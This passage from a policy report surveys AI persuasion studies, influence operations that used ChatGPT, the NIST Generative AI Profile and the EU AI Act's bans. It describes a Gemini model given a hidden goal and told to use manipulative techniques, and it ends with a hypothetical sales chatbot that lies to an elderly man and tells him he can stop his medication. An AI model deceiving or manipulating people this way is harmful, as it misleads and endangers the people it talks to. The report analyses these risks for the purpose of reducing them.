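| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

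The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is strong evidence that the AI won by supplying more information. But the limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the test can't completely separate their effects.

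The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised it by less than 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically insignificant 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

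### When persuasion becomes manipulation

All of these experiments measure persuasion, which can be legitimate. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues cited an earlier experiment in which chatbots led people to reject conspiracy beliefs, an effect that lasted at least two months. A chatbot that does this with accurate evidence has changed someone's mind without manipulating them. They also cited research in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so we can't tell from the size of an effect whether a chatbot persuaded people legitimately or manipulated them.

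In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by method. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the other person can examine, while manipulation deliberately bypasses the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They count manipulation as a harm even if the attempt fails, whereas the EU bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

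A study tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another had the same goal, but its instructions did not mention those techniques and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

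The researchers looked for eight techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. An AI judge found at least one of them in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. On policy questions, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. The openly manipulative version was better at reversing people's preferences about supplements and at strengthening their existing preferences about investments. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

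Counting manipulative techniques is therefore a poor way to measure how well a model manipulates. The count can also miss an effective method, because a made-up statistic need not involve any of the eight techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

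A long series of plausible false claims can thus look like rational persuasion while preventing people from judging the argument properly. This is manipulation if the person running the chatbot asked for falsehoods, and hallucination if the chatbot was told to be factual but made mistakes, though the voter is equally misinformed either way. Accurate claims can also "mislead by omission", as Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

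### Influence operations in 2026

An influence operation deceives people about who is speaking, so it can be manipulative even if everything it publishes is true. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most detailed recent case. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies.

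ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on X, YouTube, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. None of the YouTube videos they found had more than four views. The most popular picture on Pixiv had 108, and most of the posts on X had no engagement at all.

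ChatGPT's only known contribution to the campaign was editing reports about it. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but they do not appear to have come from OpenAI's models. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, that teams ran on their own computers.

The campaign was part of a much larger programme that the user called "cyber special operations". According to the reports, 300 people in one province worked on it and used AI for monitoring, translation and writing posts. One report recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

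Reach is a poor measure of harm when the aim is to intimidate a particular person, because only that person needs to see the threat. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and OpenAI found that such material had spread online in 2023. In another case, operators reportedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident who apparently lived in the United States. According to the reports, some targets had posted less or given up entirely, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

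OpenAI's June 2026 report describes an influence operation that used fabricated Americans. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT write comments and edit images that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, then posted them on X with links to genuine news stories. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the US, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage a former Chinese police officer there to talk about America's "dark side". A second group used ChatGPT for comments and cartoons about US tariffs, and asked for the cartoons to show Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping.

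ChatGPT contributed much more here than in the campaign against Takaichi, supplying text, pictures and code to automate social media logins, but the results were hardly better. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most posts and placed the activity in Category 1 of the Breakout Scale, which rates the spread of influence operations from 1 (lowest) to 6. This means the activity stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own accounts.

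Many Americans sincerely worry about what data centres do to electricity prices. The operators deceived people about who was raising the issue, whether or not the argument was right. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in linking their critics to China. To its credit, the company says that the worries predated the campaign, which does not appear to have changed public opinion.

An operation probably run from Russia got further by placing articles on news websites, which supplied its readers. Its user had ChatGPT write long pieces that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. Several African sites published such articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. One piece proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize,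 which the user said was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of category 4 because it reached mainstream media, although its largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers.

### Why strong effects and weak reach can both hold

A persuasive message changes nothing if nobody sees it or if people stop reading. Roughly, the average change of opinion in a population is:

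change = r × s × e

Here r is the share of people who see the message, s is the share of those who stay with it, and e is the effect on those who stay. Suppose 1% of a country's voters see an invitation to talk to a chatbot, 5% of those accept, and the conversation moves them by 10 points. The average change across all voters is 0.01 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.005 points.

Experiments measure e. Researchers recruit and pay the participants, which makes r and s close to 1. In the campaign against Takaichi, r was so small that even the most persuasive message would have had almost no effect on the public.

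A case OpenAI reported, involving the Russian network Rybar, comes close to testing how much a post's audience matters. A user linked to Rybar generated seven short posts with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The wording may have made some difference, but a gap this large almost certainly came mostly from the accounts.

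Most of these operations also published posts and articles instead of holding conversations, but this explains only part of their failure. The 2025 experiments imply that a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 still moved people by about 7 points, though those people had agreed to read it, unlike someone scrolling past a cartoon.

Some scammers have managed both to reach many people and to hold their attention. OpenAI banned a group, very probably in Cambodia, that bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There, automated software and people using ChatGPT kept up romantic conversations and asked for larger and larger payments. The scammers' own messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking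 thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. A scam can also succeed by persuading far fewer people than a political campaign usually needs to.

Companies that run popular chatbots already have a regular audience. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2026 that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A developer could influence those conversations by deciding which positions its model will argue for. The effect of each conversation fades, and frequent conversations might make up for this, but the experiments did not test that possibility.

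### The campaigns that nobody caught

The known cases are only those that somebody detected, so failures may be over-represented. OpenAI could easily miss a campaign that used only open-weight models. A competent operator might also avoid the repeated hashtags and newly created accounts that exposed several of these campaigns.

The Chinese user's reports partly address this objection because they describe work that mostly happened outside OpenAI's products. People who report to their superiors have reason to exaggerate their success, yet the reports include very few posts with a large response, and the operation's own fake accounts could have produced some of that response. However, the reports come from one user in one country, and they measure shares and comments rather than changes of opinion.

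A campaign that reaches millions of people is also hard to hide from journalists and researchers. The objection is stronger for smaller or more private operations. A fake expert with a more careful biography than Godsin's could go undetected for years. Conversations in private messages would leave almost nothing for outsiders to find, and political campaigns and covert operations reportedly already use AI for them. The public cases are therefore fairly good evidence that cheap AI text has not made mass social media campaigns successful, but they reveal little about private persuasion.

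### Takedowns and limits on models

Social media platforms can remove the accounts that spread the content. According to the Chinese user's report, they took down almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi within the first few days. These takedowns may partly explain the campaign's weak reach.

Takedowns will probably help, because AI has made text and pictures cheap to produce, but an account with many followers still takes time or money to acquire. A language model can't immediately replace one that is removed. Platforms can also look for signs of coordination between accounts, such as matching creation dates, without deciding whether each post is true or whether AI wrote it.

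Takedowns rarely end an operation, though. In November 2025, accounts probably run by the same people began posting the same pictures of Takaichi under a slightly different hashtag. The user's activity also led to a website that OpenAI had already linked to "Spamouflage", a Chinese network that Meta publicly attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Articles on news sites also stay online after the accounts are removed, unless editors take them down.

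Operators can also use a platform's reporting system against their targets. The Chinese user claimed that colleagues had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. X had restricted the account by late November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm the cause. This tactic would be easier on a platform that removes accounts faster and with less human review.

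Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi and to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a prominent Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". The first refusal did not stop the campaign, but it may have delayed the operators. As with surveillance, a harmful request can look the same as a harmless one. A worried householder might also ask for a comment about rising electricity bills, so the developer has to look at an account's overall activity. Operators can again avoid the developer's limits by using open-weight models, and the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that such a model does not need to be large to be persuasive.

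Another option is to limit how a chatbot argues. Shorter, slower replies reduced the AI's effect by about 4 points in the 2026 experiments, but they would also frustrate users who want detailed answers. Labels that identify AI-written text look less promising, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that they did not make messages less persuasive.

Training for accuracy seems the best of these limits. Accurate claims persuade about as well as inaccurate ones, so a charity or political party would lose little if its chatbot had to be truthful, and the people it talked to would be better informed. But a chatbot trained for accuracy can still present facts selectively, and such training would not have exposed the supposed Americans who complained about their electricity bills.

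## The NIST Generative AI Profile and how other frameworks classify the same failures

Courts, employers, platforms and AI companies have mostly dealt with these failures one at a time. A risk framework lists them together so that an organisation can check a generative system for all of them. The best-known American example comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1) in 2024.

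NIST published the profile in July 2024 as a companion to its general AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. Both are voluntary. The profile describes twelve risks that are new with generative AI or that generative AI makes worse, and then suggests 212 actions. It sorts the actions under the general framework's four functions:

- Govern (GV): set policies, thresholds and responsibilities.
- Map (MP): work out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
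- Measure (MS): test for the risks.
- Manage (MG): act on the results, monitor the system in use and switch it off if necessary.

Each action has an identifier and one or more tags naming the risks it addresses. MS-2.5-003, for example, is the third action under heading 2.5 of Measure, and its tag is "Confabulation".

### Where the four failures fall

NIST gives hallucination its own category, called confabulation. It covers false content presented confidently, as well as output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the system wrote earlier, so it includes the older meaning from research on automatic summaries. NIST calls confabulation "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", because they reproduce the statistical patterns of their training data. This agrees with the first half of the argument that Kalai and colleagues made a year later. The profile does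 not address the second half, about tests that reward guessing, and none of its suggested actions involves rewarding abstention.

NIST puts bias amplification under "harmful bias or homogenization", which also covers systems that work less well for some groups or languages and output that is too uniform. It connects uniformity with "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same model in the same way, it is 30%. Real employers look for similar things, so their decisions are never fully independent, but an applicant rejected by one employer is much less likely to be accepted by another if both use the same model.

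The NIST Generative AI Profile splits manipulation between two categories. "Information integrity" covers content that blurs fact and opinion or that could serve a disinformation campaign, so it includes influence operations. "Human-AI configuration" covers how people relate to a system, such as by treating it as human, relying on it too much or becoming emotionally entangled with it. A chatbot that persuades a voter with one-sided facts fits neither category well, because the facts are accurate and the voter may know that the chatbot is a machine.

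The NIST profile has no category for surveillance, and the word does not appear in its descriptions of the twelve risks or in any of its actions. The closest category is "data privacy", which covers the leakage and the unauthorised use, disclosure or de-anonymisation of personal information. Lermen and colleagues' agent de-anonymised people when it put names to forum accounts. NIST also warns that models can infer sensitive facts by combining scattered sources, and that an inference can hurt someone even if it is wrong. But most of the category concerns information that a system leaks by accident or that a developer should not have collected. If an agency with full legal authority uses a model to read millions of public posts, it has not leaked any information, and its use may not count as unauthorised.

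### Malfunction, misuse and the baseline for bias

In footnote 5, NIST offers "one possible way" to sort the twelve risks into larger groups:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Technical or model risks (malfunction) | Confabulation; harmful bias and homogenization; data privacy; dangerous or violent recommendations; problems with third-party components |
| Misuse by humans | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; data privacy; human-AI configuration; obscene, degrading or abusive content; information integrity; information security |
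| Ecosystem or societal risks | Data privacy; environmental impacts; intellectual property |

Data privacy is in all three groups, which makes sense. A model that recites someone's address from its training data has malfunctioned, while a stalker who asks a model to work out an address is misusing it. The drawback is that a company can prevent leaks, assume it has dealt with data privacy, and never think about surveillance.

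Placing human-AI configuration under misuse is stranger, because the category includes automation bias, as when a doctor trusts a wrong summary without intending harm. NIST acknowledges that some risks belong to more than one group. It took the scheme partly from the interim version of the first International AI Safety Report, so their similarity is not independent support for the scheme.

Footnote 8 addresses a problem that also arises in studies of image generators, where researchers must choose a reference for comparison. NIST writes that calling something a harm requires a baseline against which the AI system makes things worse, and that people can disagree about the right baseline when the harm is a difference between groups. NIST therefore emphasises examples in which somebody is worse off than they would have been without any AI system.

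This is a useful baseline for some decisions, but it can make a biased tool look harmless. Suppose an employer's recruiters invite 10% of white applicants and 8% of equally qualified Black applicants to interview, and new software changes these figures to 10% and 9%. Neither group is worse off, so the software has done no harm by this standard, although it still treats equally qualified people differently. The baseline is also hard to apply to pictures, because someone without an image generator might have used a stock photograph, hired an illustrator or done without. NIST gives the example that image generators underrepresent women and minorities among chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges, but it does not state a baseline.

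### The suggested actions

The tags show how unevenly the actions cover the relevant categories. An action can have several tags, so the rows overlap.

| Tag | Govern | Map | Measure | Manage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Harmful bias and homogenization | 12 | 9 | 24 | 12 | 57 |
| Data privacy | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 29 |
| Information integrity | 15 | 14 | 30 | 14 | 73 |
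| Human-AI configuration | 14 | 10 | 23 | 11 | 58 |

Information integrity probably leads because the public working group that advised NIST on the document focused on four subjects: governance, pre-release testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance, or tracing where content came from and how it has changed. Many of the information-integrity actions concern watermarks, metadata and other provenance markings. These can help a newspaper decide whether a photograph is real, but they would have done little about the campaigns that OpenAI exposed, most of which failed to find an audience.

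The count for confabulation is low partly because of how the actions are tagged. MP-2.3-003 recommends fact-checking a system's output, an obvious response to hallucination, but its only tag is information integrity. MS-2.6-006, which recommends checking how a system handles requests to help with manipulation, extortion and impersonation, has tags for weapons and information security. MS-2.10-001 recommends having testers try to make a system reveal people's locations, but it lacks the data privacy tag. An organisation that filters the list by tag will miss some of the most relevant actions.

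These are the main ones for each failure, whatever their tags:

| Failure | Main suggested actions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Set minimum performance thresholds for release (GV-1.3-002); compare output with known facts (MP-2.3-001) and fact-check it (MP-2.3-003); verify sources and citations before and after release (MS-2.5-003); record errors and near misses (MG-4.3-002) |
| Bias amplification | Track the risks of model collapse and monoculture (GV-1.3-005); use test data that represent the actual users (MP-1.2-002); run bias benchmarks (MS-2.11-001) and fairness assessments (MS-2.11-002); look for sources of bias in the training data (MS-2.11-004); re-sample or re-rank to reduce it (MG-2.2-004) |
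| Surveillance | Publish rules against illegal uses (GV-1.4-002); detect personal data in output (MP-4.1-009); use anonymisation and similar techniques (MS-2.2-004); test whether the system reveals locations or identities (MS-2.10-001) |
| Manipulation | Decide which requests the system should refuse (GV-3.2-003); consider telling people that they are dealing with AI (MP-5.1-003); test requests for manipulation and impersonation (MS-2.6-006); filter harmful or false content (MG-3.2-005) |

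Most of the actions begin with a verb such as "establish", "document" or "consider", and leave the hard decisions to the organisation. MS-2.11-002 is more specific than most because it names several measures of fairness, but these measures can conflict. "Demographic parity" requires a tool to select the same share of each group, while "equal opportunity" requires it to select the same share of the qualified people in each group. If 50% of one group's applicants are qualified and 40% of another's, a tool that selects exactly the qualified ones satisfies equal opportunity and violates demographic parity. NIST recommends applying such measures "where appropriate", without specifying which should take priority when they conflict.

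The actions against surveillance are the weakest. Most of them protect people whose data are in the system, not people whom the system's user wants to watch. GV-1.4-002 concerns illegal uses, so it would not have helped in the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which was asking for all lawful uses. More fundamentally, the framework helps organisations manage risks they want to avoid, but an agency that buys a model to monitor dissidents regards the monitoring as a benefit.

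Version 1.1 of NIST's separate Privacy Framework, completed on 8 December 2026 (NIST, 2026), goes a little further. *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the update addresses details that people never shared but that AI can infer. Staab and colleagues tested this kind of inference on Reddit users. However, the Privacy Framework is another tool for organisations that want to handle data responsibly, so the same difficulty applies.

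### Following a false patient summary through the four functions

NIST's example of confabulation is a model that summarises patients' records and invents or changes a detail, which could lead a doctor to make the wrong diagnosis or choose the wrong treatment. The profile does not apply its list of actions to this example, though a hospital could.

Under Govern, the hospital would start before buying anything. GV-1.3-002 calls for minimum thresholds for approval, such as no more than one summary in 1,000 with an invented drug or allergy. GV-6.2-007 suggests a contract that specifies who is liable when something goes wrong and how the supplier may change the model, and GV-1.7-001 calls for a way to deactivate the system.

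Under Map, the hospital would decide what the summaries are for (MP-1.1-002). A summary that helps a doctor find the right page of a record is much less dangerous than one that replaces the record. The hospital would also need correct answers to test against (MP-2.3-001), which means paying clinicians to read complete records and list what a good summary must contain.

Under Measure, NIST warns against judging a system by narrow or anecdotal tests (MS-2.5-001). It says that a good result on a professional licensing exam does not guarantee reliable performance in that profession. NIST also recommends testing under realistic conditions (MS-4.2-002), and the hospital would have to decide how many summaries to check. Suppose clinicians check 300 and find no invented details. If the true error rate were 1%, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none (0.99³⁰⁰), so the test suggests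 only that the rate is probably below 1%. At 1,000 summaries a day, that could mean almost ten false ones. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would have to check about 3,000 without finding an error.

Under Manage, the hospital would monitor the system in use (MG-4.1-002), record errors and near misses (MG-4.3-002), and follow criteria it had already set for switching the system off (MG-2.4-004). If a model performed outside its limits, the hospital would retrain or withdraw it (MG-3.2-009).

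The doctor is the weak point here, because the hospital will learn of a false allergy only if somebody compares the summary with the record, and people do this less as a system improves. MS-4.2-004 suggests tracking how often people override the system, but a low number could mean either that the summaries are good or that nobody reads the originals any more. The hospital could find out which by continuing to check a random sample of summaries against the full records, although this would take up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

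Going through the list is still worthwhile, because it makes the hospital choose the threshold, the test and the shutdown rule before a patient is hurt. But NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, so two hospitals could both follow the profile and accept very different error rates.

### How other frameworks sort the same failures

Other frameworks classify risks by different criteria. The 2026 International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues groups them by how the harm comes about, into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has one taxonomy of subjects and another of causes, as Li and colleagues note. The taxonomy of causes classifies risks by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after release.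 China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, separates risks inherent in the technology, risks in its application, and the wider effects that follow.

| Framework | Hallucination | Bias amplification | Surveillance | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST profile | Confabulation | Harmful bias or homogenization | No category; closest is data privacy | Information integrity; human-AI configuration |
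| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malfunctions | No section of its own | No section of its own | Malicious use |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Misinformation | Discrimination and toxicity | Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious actors and misuse |
| China's framework 2.0 | Inherent risk | Inherent risk | No category; closest is unlawful collection or use of data | Risk in application |

The frameworks largely agree about hallucination and manipulation. They differ most over surveillance, which only the MIT repository names in a category, alongside disinformation and large-scale influence. The repository draws partly on academic lists that already included surveillance, such as the one by Weidinger and colleagues. Governments wrote or commissioned the other three documents, which may partly explain the difference, since governments are the most likely customers for mass surveillance.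 But four documents are too few to establish this, and the EU is a counterexample because its AI Act prohibits several surveillance practices.

MIT's questions about cause help in choosing a remedy. People caused the harm from the fake accounts that attacked Sanae Takaichi, and they did so deliberately and after release, which points towards takedowns and law. When a system produces a biased picture of a mechanic, the system causes the harm unintentionally. The picture appears after release, but much of the cause lies in captions that developers collected beforehand, so either answer about timing is reasonable. In *Mata v. Avianca*, there are two answers to who caused the harm, because ChatGPT invented the cases and the lawyers filed them. A database needs one answer for each entry, but an organisation looking for a remedy should probably record both.

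### Which failures people report and notice

NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Organisations often estimate likelihood from past incidents. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 cases that the public AI Incident Database reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025 into nine categories. Huwyler counted 81 cases of misuse (61%), 36 of unreliable output (27%) and seven involving suppliers (5%). The other six categories, which include bias and privacy, account for the remaining nine cases.

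These figures are rough because Huwyler worked alone and the paper contradicts itself. Another passage describes the 133 incidents as dating from 2019 to 2025, with unreliable output and bias as the most common failures. The large share for misuse does agree with Li and colleagues' earlier study of 499 incidents.

Huwyler suggests that bias looks rare because it often happens inside organisations that don't disclose it. This is plausible, and surveillance is probably underreported for the same reason. Surveillance is also missing from Huwyler's list of misuses, which includes deepfakes, disinformation and employees' unapproved use of AI. An analyst could put a surveillance case under misuse in general, but would have no reason to look for one.

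The public also notices some failures much more than others, as the survey by Li and colleagues showed for hallucinations and data problems. Participants imagined using a fictional chatbot called Waso, so that their opinions of real products such as ChatGPT would not affect their answers. The researchers classified social bias in the training data under "data quality issues", which users normally cannot see. They also cite a survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, in which people considered most chatbot risks unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation.

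Li and colleagues found that many participants wanted users and the public, as well as government and industry, to help deal with the risks. Users can catch an invented court case by looking it up, but they can't easily detect bias in a hiring tool, because each applicant sees only one decision.

Incident counts and public concern therefore skew towards failures that are sudden and visible. Suppose a hiring tool lowers one group's chance of an interview by two percentage points, and 50,000 members of that group apply. The group loses about 1,000 interviews, but no single rejection looks like an incident. An organisation that estimated likelihood from a database of news reports would put this risk near the bottom of its list, even though the harm is almost certain. The tests under MS-2.11 are a better guide because they don't depend on anyone noticing the harm.

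### Misinformation, diversity and "unbiased" AI

NIST wrote the profile under an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. That July, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), Trump issued an AI Action Plan and signed an order to prevent "woke AI" in the federal government. The plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

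The instruction concerned the general framework, but if NIST edited the profile in the same way, the guidance on manipulation and bias would lose the most. Misinformation is part of information integrity, one of the two categories that cover manipulation. Demographic diversity comes up in actions such as MP-1.2-001, which recommends that varied teams assess the risks. The definition of confabulation mentions neither misinformation nor diversity, and the guidance on data privacy would hardly change.

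The order on "woke AI" sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into their contracts.

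The administration argues that developers sacrificed accuracy to diversity goals, and that people who rely on AI for information need answers without a hidden political agenda. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the US Founding Fathers. Google's account of the Gemini episode supports part of this argument. Supporters can also point out that the order covers only what the government buys, so companies may sell other models to everyone else.

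Opponents can reply that a risk remains even if a framework drops the word for it. Language models still invent facts, image generators still show almost no female mechanics, and a company that uses the shortened list may not test for either. Opponents can also object that there is no agreed way to measure neutrality. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology, so a developer worried about losing contracts might adjust a model to suit the government in power, which would also be a political bias.

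The government has good evidence that correcting for bias can produce falsehoods, but this is a reason to test the corrections, not to stop measuring bias. Gao and colleagues' hiring audit supports continued measurement because the same test found bias in both directions, and either side could use it without accepting the other's politics. Neutrality is harder to test in image generators because someone must first choose a reference. Footnote 8 in the profile discusses that choice more openly than the order does.

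The truth-seeking principle helps with one of the four failures, confabulation. NIST only suggests that organisations look for it, while a federal contract can require a supplier to address it. A requirement to acknowledge uncertainty also comes closer to rewarding abstention than anything in the profile. Its effect depends largely on how agencies check compliance, since a supplier could technically comply by adding a general warning to every answer.

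### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The vocabulary changed again on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that he signed the order after a White House meeting with technology executives. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes.

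*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports the White House's view that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The White House argues that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they first spoke of artificial intelligence. The order still uses the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition.

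California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by ordering state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". The federal wording is broad enough to include an email spam filter, but Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to reserve "super intelligence" for models that approach or reach that level. This is close to the industry's usual meaning, a mostly hypothetical intellect that surpasses people in nearly every field.

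The old term, "AI," has practical advantages for risk management. A company that works in several countries will now find the same kind of system called "SI" in federal guidance and "AI" almost everywhere else. The new name might also encourage overreliance, which NIST warned about in 2024. NIST also noted then that the word "hallucination" gives machines human characteristics. It would be easy to test whether a hospital's doctors would trust a "super intelligence" summary more than an "AI" summary.

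NIST has adopted the new term. Its website now has a topic page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), dated nine years before the order. In November 2026 the agency published a report on "SI incidents", based on a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers cyberattacks on these systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", so NIST still makes the distinction in footnote 5 under the new name. The workshop was also a response to the July 2025 Action Plan, so the plan that directed NIST to delete some risks from its framework also led it to study how organisations handle incidents. NIST names better evidence collection and information sharing as areas for future work, and both could improve on databases that depend on news reports.

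On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", the successor to its general 2023 framework, for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

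## The EU AI Act: which of the four failures the law names

The European Union's AI Act, officially *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is legally binding, unlike NIST's voluntary profile. It applies to "providers", which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and to "deployers", which use them professionally. A provider outside the EU must also comply if people in the EU use its system's output.

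The Act bans some kinds of manipulation and surveillance outright. It deals with bias mainly through rules on the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. No article specifically covers hallucination, so anyone harmed by a false answer has to rely on general duties of accuracy. The most useful of these is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not the Act.

### The bans on manipulation and surveillance

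Five of the bans in Article 5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, matter most here:

| Practice | What an authority has to show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative techniques | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision; they decide differently as a result; significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | Lawful advertising and medical treatment are not covered as such |
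| Exploiting vulnerability | The system exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation and materially distorts their behaviour; significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | The same |
| Social scoring | The system rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits; the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or in an unrelated context | Scores with neither effect |
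| Untargeted scraping of faces | The system builds or expands a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | None listed |
| Real-time biometric identification | Police use the system to identify people at a distance in public places as events happen | Finding victims and missing people; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

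The police exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. Searching recorded video afterwards falls under the rules for high-risk systems instead of this ban.

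A company that breaks any of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million.

The surveillance bans mostly concern faces and bodies, but the users OpenAI banned were interested in what people wrote. A tool that searches Facebook for calls to attend a demonstration collects no faces. Article 5 also prohibits using biometric data to infer someone's political opinions, but a written comment is not biometric data. The ban on social scoring comes closest to covering this kind of monitoring. It would probably apply if a city rated residents by their posts and gave those with low ratings worse access to housing, but not if the city only kept a list of the ratings. The GDPR restricts such lists because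 it gives political opinions special protection.

The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. If a European defence ministry had the same dispute with a supplier that the US Defense Department had with Anthropic, the Act would not settle it. The Act still covers a system sold to both the police and an intelligence service.

### Applying the manipulation ban to a sales chatbot

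Suppose an online shop uses a chatbot to sell food supplements. The chatbot befriends a 78-year-old widower, falsely tells him only three bottles are left, and says the supplement can replace his blood-pressure tablets. He buys a year's supply and stops taking the tablets.

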